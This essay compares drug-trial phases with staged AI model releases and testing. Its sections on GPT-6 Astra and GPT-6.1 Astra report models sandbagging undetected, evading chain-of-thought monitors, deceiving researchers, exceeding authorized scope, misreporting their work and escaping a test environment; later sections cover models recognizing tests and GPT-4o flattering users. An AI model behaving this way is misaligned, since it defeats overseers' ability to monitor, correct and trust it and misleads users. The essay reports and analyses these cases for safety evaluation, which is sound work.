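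AstraZeneca made its selection rules stricter and checks each project against fixed criteria. Filipova and colleagues cite a failure rate of 78% for 102 of its drugs between 2012 and 2016, compared with around 90% for the rest of the industry. The gap is large, though luck or the company's choice of diseases may explain part of it.

### Drugs designed with AI

Since about 2015, companies have used machine learning to find disease targets and design molecules that act on them. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* counts 75 such molecules that had entered trials by 2023. Nearly 90% of those that finished Phase I passed it, compared with 40 to 65% of drugs historically, and about 40% passed Phase II.

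The Phase II figure is based on very few drugs. In the 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues that made these rates widely known, 21 of 24 molecules passed Phase I and 4 of 10 passed Phase II. The 95% confidence interval for the Phase II rate is 12% to 74%, so AI could have greatly raised the chance of passing Phase II or lowered it. Reviewers usually call 40% the historical norm, but the rate in Chancellor's data is much lower, at 28%.

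IQVIA's newer count compares AI-enabled drugs from small companies with other drugs from similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I, a substantial advantage, according to Roland. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few had finished Phase III to analyze. The cohort was small because IQVIA included only programs whose use of AI it could verify.

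*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Success in Phase I depends mostly on the molecule, including how well the body absorbs it and whether it acts on unintended targets, and AI seems good at designing molecules that do well on both. Success in Phase II depends on whether the target matters in the disease. Most programs in IQVIA's cohort used AI to design a molecule against a target biologists already knew, so there was little reason to expect better results in Phase II.

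Even the Phase I advantage may have another cause. Andreas Bender and colleagues argue that most of these programs work on established biology with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A small company with one drug and impatient investors also has a strong motive to go on to Phase II, which counts as passing Phase I. IQVIA's comparison with similar companies addresses this motive but not the choice of biology and chemistry.

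The first randomized result for a drug with both an AI-selected target and an AI-designed molecule came in 2025. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib was tested against lung scarring in 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by about 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by about 20 on placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and results from groups that small often shrink in larger trials.

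If AI raised the Phase I success rate from 47% to 75% and changed nothing else, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be a real gain, but the expensive failures would still happen in later phases.

### What a 90% failure rate means

Filipova and colleagues collected 60 estimates of how often drugs failed in human trials from 1963 to 2017. The failure rate was about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. Because most failures had biological causes, they argue that preclinical testing, much of it in animals, predicts human results poorly and that methods based on human cells should be used for more of it. Several of the researchers work for groups that oppose animal experiments or for companies that develop the alternatives, though the team registered its methods before collecting the data.

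Chancellor gives the opposite view. Companies pursued the easy targets first, and each approved drug sets a higher standard for the next one. Companies could get a high success rate by copying drugs that already work, so a falling rate may mean that they are taking on harder diseases such as Alzheimer's. He thinks an early, well-founded decision to stop developing a drug deserves to be celebrated like an approval.

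In the screening model, even perfect trials would reject 80 of the 100 drugs, because 80 don't work. Phase II is meant to reject such drugs before they reach larger trials. If each Phase II trial has 200 patients and each Phase III trial has 3,000, testing in sequence takes 92,000 patients and finds 14.4 of the 20 working drugs. Sending all 100 drugs straight to Phase III would take 300,000 patients to find 18, and about two useless drugs would also pass.

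But this argument defends the trials, not the choice of drugs that enter them. It doesn't explain why so few candidates work after 60 years of progress in biology. If Harrison's figures are typical, toxicity explains only about a quarter of the later failures, so better safety tests would not prevent most of them. Better evidence about which drug targets matter in people would probably prevent more.

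The evidence that phased trials catch failures early is also weakest in Phase III, where failure costs the most. Nearly half of the drugs that enter Phase III are never approved, and by then thousands of people may have taken them. Wong and colleagues found that Phase II trials of drugs that went no further ended about eight months sooner than those of drugs that advanced. In Phase III, however, trials of failed drugs ended about three months later than trials of successful ones.

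## How AI models are released in stages

Companies that build AI models also widen access in steps, which is called staged release. A new model typically goes to the company's own staff, then to outside testers, then to a limited group of customers, and finally to anyone who signs up or pays. American developers currently choose their own stages and decide when a model moves to the next one, though some people want a regulator to approve AI models as the FDA approves drugs.

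### GPT-2

The best-known early example of a staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and GPT-2 could continue almost any passage a user typed. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others, so it first published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

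Between these steps, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave the larger versions to a few research groups. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from different versions. The average rating was about 6.9 out of 10 for the full model and 6.7 for the next largest, which was already public. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

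Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI increased the size of the model at each step, not the group of users. In that respect the release was more like the rising doses of a Phase I trial than the sequence from Phase I to Phase III. OpenAI also could not recall a version once people had copied it. By August two other researchers had published their own model as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding, so the last stage of the delay probably achieved little.

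OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now keep their most capable models on servers they control, so they can give a few customers access at a time and withdraw a model within about a day.

### The stages in 2026

The table is modeled on the one for drugs in the first section, with a column for any public rule that would stop the next step. Companies may have stricter rules that they don't publish.

| Stage | Main question | People exposed | Evidence | Who can stop it | Public rule on what result halts the next step |
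|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests inside the company | What harm could the model do, and does it stay within its limits? | Only the testers, if the test environment holds | Benchmarks, attacks by experts, simulated tasks | Developer | Partial: dangerous abilities require safeguards, but the safeguards have no pass mark |
| Internal use | Can staff safely work with it? | The developer's staff | Tests of the model's behavior, monitoring | Developer | Partial: OpenAI requires a check first, without a public pass mark |
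| Outside testers | Can specialists find dangers or get past the safeguards? | Small groups of specialists | The testers' findings | Developer; testers can only advise | None known |
| Limited access | Do the safeguards hold in real work? | From about 50 to several hundred organizations | Feedback and usage records | Developer | None known |
| General access | What happens in ordinary use? | Up to hundreds of millions | Monitoring and complaints | Developer; the US government has intervened | None known |

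The first row needs a caveat because a model can do harm before it is released. In 2026, test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other companies' systems online (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

The nearest thing to a stopping rule is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the highest cybersecurity level, Critical, and a model reaches that level if it meets either one. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

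OpenAI can still release a model that crosses the threshold, but it must add safeguards until they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides when they do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly pairs levels of ability, for instance in cyberattacks or biological weapons, with measures to reduce the risk.

A drug sponsor has to name the result that counts as success before the pivotal trial begins. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, proposes something similar for AI in medicine. It divides testing into three phases: the general model, the product built on it, and monitoring after release. The second phase often ends with a trial in which the AI runs silently alongside doctors, a pilot in a clinic, or a staged rollout. Clinicians and developers would agree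 on numerical pass marks for each phase, based on how dangerous a mistake would be, instead of using a universal cutoff. This is sensible, since a tool that advises people with chest pain should have a smaller margin for error than one that drafts discharge summaries. But the team that wants to launch the product would often set the pass marks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a limited release in April 2026, to around 50 organizations according to Dataconomy (2026). Nearly six months later, Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic was still limiting the model to a small number of trusted organizations. By then, Anthropic had released other models to the public under the Mythos and Fable names.

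Anthropic itself decided to restrict access to this model and kept the restriction even as it sold related models widely, so the limited stage, at least for this model, was not a brief step before general access.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 the company thought the model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it delayed parts of the development and release to strengthen the safeguards. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first Critical model and that the safeguards were now good enough. It began the rollout two days later.

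OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations in a program named Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that even the short wait annoyed customers, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for it.

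Since OpenAI announced the second group along with the first, its decision to go wider can't have depended much on what the first organizations found. The evidence came almost entirely from tests before release:

- **Misuse.** OpenAI tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model itself therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, and separate filters were there to catch some of the rest.
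- **Cheating.** OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did.
- **Ordinary work.** In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programmers, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

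However, Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading this text. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it did so without the monitors noticing. It also sometimes evaded them during sabotage exercises.

OpenAI gave two fair reasons not to be too alarmed. Astra did these things when testers told it to, and in the other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But a model could in principle fake the favorable results, and Astra is better at faking than the model before it. OpenAI could make the decision on its own, but I would expect a regulator to have asked for more evidence.

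### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to vetted cybersecurity experts through its Fairwind Program. Google checks the background of organizations that apply. Members may give access only to their own security teams, must track which employees use it, and may not share or resell it, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. The program has more than 650 partners, as Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports, though some may not have received Argon.

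Google planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards and set no date for wider access, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Wider access came 13 days later, on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". Consumers without a paid subscription still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

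By then, Google's programmers were submitting over 35% more code written with AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Those figures show that the model is useful, but they have little bearing on whether a stranger could misuse it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the risks of misuse and includes testing by independent outsiders. An internal committee, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, approves model releases, according to Google (2026).

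Unlike any drug trial, the limited stage can also give defenders a head start. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave businesses access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. Such a head start can be worthwhile even if the company learns nothing about the model from it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A new version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

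OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks, which it described a week later. The automated tests looked good, and so did the A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery. It released the update despite their unease because the other results were favorable.

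By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The update had passed partly because of how OpenAI trained it. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI then used users' reactions to judge the result, so it was testing for much the same thing it had trained the model to produce. In a drug trial, user approval would be a surrogate endpoint, and like the suppression of irregular heartbeats in CAST, it improved while the outcome that mattered got worse.

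A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would have measured the wrong thing more precisely. The testers' impressions, though few and subjective, were better evidence. OpenAI later promised to treat behavior problems as grounds to block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. The company had planned to release the model in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

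*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, telling reporters that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. According to the Hong Kong outlet etnet (2026), Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had gone backwards in two respects and did not meet the conditions for release.

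Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as its best model yet at staying within its authorized scope. The next version was somewhat worse at this, so good results for one version are limited evidence about its successor, even when the name barely changes.

OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a launch in the middle of a fierce race with Anthropic. But outsiders can't tell how close it came to releasing the model. Jain's statement refers to conditions for release without specifying the results a model must achieve, and a slightly better model might have been released. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, having just paused training of its most capable models after another of its agents got out of its test environment. It is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped a launch without that pressure.

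OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. On 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, Bloomberg reports. The company has promoted it as its most capable model for complex professional work.

### What governments do

Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test AI models before release if the developer agrees, but they cannot forbid a release. In late 2024 they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch. The British institute has since tested newer agents from both companies, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*.

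On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary arrangement for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the arrangement, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and choose those partners together with the government.

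Unlike a drug sponsor, who must file an IND and wait 30 days, an AI developer may skip the process. If it takes part, the government gets at most 30 days. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. It covers only cybersecurity, so a model that was dangerous in another way would not qualify.

The executive order's terms could have been somewhat stronger. A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump put off signing that month over concerns about regulation, Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The White House later insisted that it was not overseeing AI models, saying such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation, according to the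 law firm King & Spalding.

Google gave the government early access to Argon. OpenAI went through what its president, Greg Brockman, called its "standard testing process" with the government before launching Astra. He declined to explain that process when Fortune (2026) asked, so the public can't know what the government tested, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

The government has intervened more than the order suggests. Arab News reports that in the month Trump signed the order, the government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to the Mythos and Fable models it had already released to the public. The Pentagon separately bans Mythos and reaffirmed its ban on 3 September. Anthropic had no rules to consult like those that govern the FDA's clinical holds.

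Companies have also offered to let outsiders watch more closely. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month both companies joined other developers in signing a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to police the risks of their own systems. Evaluators inside a company could see test results such as those for GPT-6.1 Astra before a launch decision, which would be better than learning about them from the press. But because the company admits them voluntarily, it can also ask them to leave.

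## Controlled trials and rare-event estimates for AI systems

OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a randomized trial, but it only compared two versions of a model. To find out what a model adds to what people can already do, researchers run uplift trials, in which they randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI.

### Uplift trials

Biosecurity specialists worry that AI could teach beginners the laboratory skills needed to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone, using a harmless virus,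 on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a dangerous one.

The study used many of the safeguards of a good drug trial. The researchers registered the primary endpoint in advance, and an independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to groups. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups, so the people who scored them didn't know who had used AI. The participants did know which group they were in. The analysis counted the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures in their assigned groups.

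Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the effect of AI could be anything from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. By the sample-size formula used for the heart trial, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people per arm.

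The results for single tasks hint at a modest benefit from AI. In growing human cells, 69% of participants succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial can't show whether a beginner could manage the whole project.

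METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial of how AI affects programmers' speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

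That result is now out of date. In August 2025 METR started a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, and 4% less among the 47 newcomers, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) calls these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger.

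Drug researchers face the same difficulty once doctors can prescribe a drug, because patients who believe in it won't risk getting a placebo. Asking people how much they gain isn't a good substitute for a trial. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the value AI adds to their work, but the developers in its first trial had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the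 debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its advantage disappeared.

In the fourth study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person than the neutral chat, and AI raised about 21 pence more.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI's nor the humans' effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid for conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign for that long.

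For each trial, the table gives the smallest effect the trial had an 80% chance of detecting, estimated roughly from the trial's size or confidence interval.

| Trial | Newest models tested | First published | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the last weeks | February 2026 | A rise in success from 6.6% to about 20% |
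| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | About 20% less time per task |
| METR, second experiment | Coding agents of late 2025 | February 2026 | About 16% less time, if developers had submitted all their tasks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | June 2026 | About 2 points out of 100 |

Newer models were available by the time each result appeared. When Becker and colleagues published in July 2025, for example, participants in the laboratory trial were already using the next generation of Claude. If one model persuades better than expert debaters, its successor probably does too, so that finding should last. But the finding that mid-2025 models gave beginners little help in a laboratory is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with those.

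### Medical devices that use AI

Few AI-enabled medical devices have been linked to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time, even though medicine might seem the easiest field in which to require trials of AI, since regulators already demand them for drugs. Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 of them to such a trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had evaluated outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to the hospital.

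The rules allow this. Many devices reach the market because they resemble one that is already there. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2025 JAMA summit report, which notes that FDA clearance doesn't necessarily require proof of better outcomes for patients. The paper also describes a study of recalled AI devices, which found that most of those sold by publicly traded companies had never been tested clinically and that many of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

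Lunde's count probably somewhat overstates the gap. A search of trial registries can miss studies that don't name the device, and software that measures an organ on a scan may need only a comparison with expert radiologists. But a device that changes whom doctors treat could harm patients even if its readings are accurate, and only a trial on patients would show that.

Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to search a large registry and found 8,532 trials of medical AI by the end of April 2026. About 30% were randomized. In 59%, researchers were still checking the software on old records or running it silently, with no influence on treatment.

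The median trial had 193 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly between two arms, can reliably detect a fall in deaths from 20% only if the new rate is about 6.5% or lower, and few tools could have such a large effect. Rokach adds that developers may update or retrain the software while a trial is running, so the result may apply to a version that no longer exists.

### A million conversations without a failure

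Even the largest of these trials is far too small to reveal rare failures, but developers can test a model on far more conversations without involving any people. Suppose a model completes a million test conversations without a failure. By the rule of three, its true failure rate is below about 3 per million, with 95% confidence. If users have a billion conversations with it, up to about 3,000 of them could go wrong. To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion, the developer would need about three billion test conversations without a failure.

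The limit applies to each conversation, so someone who has one conversation a day for a year could face a risk of up to 365 × 3 per million, or about 1 in 900.

All this assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will do. Suppose one real conversation in 10,000 is of a kind the testers didn't think of, such as a very long one that mixes two languages, and the model fails in a tenth of those. The tests will show no failures no matter how many the developer runs. But a billion real conversations will include 100,000 of this kind and 10,000 failures, more than three times the supposed limit.

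The bound also no longer holds if someone is trying to make the model fail. Suppose a forbidden request gets through once in 1,000 tries. A user who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting an answer. He may also find a wording that works every time and post it online, and then a failure that used to happen once in 100 million requests quickly becomes common.

### Many conversations with one model

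The rule of three also requires each observation to be a separate piece of evidence. The 3,210 patients on the drug in the heart trial have 3,210 different bodies. A million test conversations all involve the same model, which tends to treat similar prompts in similar ways. If testers write 1,000 scenarios and run each one 1,000 times, they have a million conversations but have tried only 1,000 situations. Statisticians correct for such repetition with the formula

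effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of conversations and m is the number per scenario. The correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ρ = 0.1, the million conversations give about as much information as 10,000 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 3 per million to roughly 3 per 10,000. With ρ = 1, they give only as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

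Trials with people need a similar correction when one person contributes several results. Becker and colleagues had 246 tasks but only 16 developers, and many people in the persuasion experiments had several conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for these repeated conversations in their statistical model.

Even a million completely different conversations show only how one model behaves, much as a million measurements of one patient describe only that patient. A new version therefore needs its own tests, as the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra showed. A faulty update can also change the answers every user gets within days, as happened when GPT-4o began flattering users, whereas a drug's side effect usually harms patients one at a time.

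### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Even if tests produce no failures, developers can measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at Anthropic, builds on the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that the model refuses in every test may still have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer.

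The researchers estimate this probability for each test prompt, take the ten highest, and look at how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. On a suitable scale the points lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance (10⁻³). The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of 10^−1.5, or 3%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of 10^−0.75, or 18%. A developer that tested 1,000 prompts could therefore predict a serious risk without having observed any harmful answers.

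Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some much larger misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

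In these tests the larger set came from the same source as the smaller one. Jones and colleagues didn't study users who behave differently from the test prompts or attackers who adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail badly on real prompts. They applied it to real users' chatbot messages labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

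They explain that a small sample may miss a rare kind of prompt that causes most of the harm, like the mixed-language conversations in the example above. The line then describes only the common prompts, and drawing it better cannot make up for the missing ones. They suggest instead training the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. However, the training also changes the model, and they tested it on language models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

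Other researchers use importance sampling, in which they test prompts that are likely to cause a failure, then scale down the result. If they try a risky kind of prompt 1,000 times as often as users do, they count each failure as a thousandth of one. This can take far fewer tests than random sampling, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one such method often finds no triggering prompt for the rarest failures and so estimates their rate as zero. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) needs access to the model's internal parameters, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

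In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start with ordinary sampling, then shift computation towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during testing.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test a new model on past conversations instead of guessing what users will do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer, and had a newer model write a replacement. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behavior, and the researchers compared the rates with the rates after the newer model's release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

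Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating with a calculator tool. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools worked.

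The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of bad behavior are always much more common than others. Overall, the predictions were about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. The simulation was more useful when behavior changed. The researchers predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

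The method also can't measure very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of bad behavior at about 3 cases per 100,000 conversations, so a failure just below it would occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism.

### Models that recognize tests

An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem similar to the one that blinding addresses in drug trials. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model recognized it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

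The comparison with blinding is only partly accurate. In both cases, a good result may come from information available to the person or model being tested, and the remedy is to remove the clues. But patients in a blinded trial know they are in a trial and are unaware only of which treatment they got. A drug's chemical effect also doesn't depend on being observed, so it will be the same after approval, while a model that behaved well only during tests would lose all of its good behavior on release. The closer medical comparison is a patient who takes his pills only in the days before a blood test, which makes the treatment seem to be working.

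A control arm doesn't solve this problem either. If both models recognize the test, a fair comparison shows which behaves better when tested, but the ranking could differ in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues found that models recognized replays of real conversations as tests far less often than they recognized traditional evaluations, and about as often as they suspected a test in real use. But the method works best for situations that ordinary users already create. To learn whether a model would help with a serious cyberattack or sabotage its developer's work, testers usually have to invent the situation, and invented situations are easier to recognize as tests.

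Researchers also usually detect recognition by reading a model's chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, so a low rate of detected recognition is weaker evidence for Astra than for its predecessor.

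## Does the sequence of phases fit AI models?

AI developers now decide when a model moves to the next stage of release. Under a drug-style system, a regulator would have to agree first. Some people want both the stages and the regulator, and others want only the stages.

### Approval before release

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said on a podcast in October 2026 that a company can't invent a drug and just start selling it. It must first convince the FDA, he said, which takes about $1 billion worth of work. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that he called this "the very least we should have for AI". According to Financial Express, Hinton doesn't want AI development to stop, but he guesses that there is "a year or two before everything gets much worse".

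Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, also compared AI testing to drug approval in May 2026. The White House stepped back from the idea, and its June executive order made testing voluntary. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, published a proposal for licensing on the FDA model in 2023.

The AI Now Institute argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, because a company that can't sell without approval has a strong incentive to comply. Large technology companies often treat fines as a cost of doing business. The report takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, but it includes a proposal by Altman, who asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable systems, set specific tests and require independent audits.

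### Learner plates

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants AI models to be approved in stages rather than all at once. The country's medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up the commission in September 2025, and the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares its main proposal to the L-plates that learner drivers put on their cars. Hospitals would start using a new model under close supervision, and the regulator would authorize it more fully once it had proved safe in real care. Monitoring would continue as long as the model was in use.

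The first hospitals would be those that can show they are ready for AI, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) notes that the proposals are only advice and that the government has promised a response.

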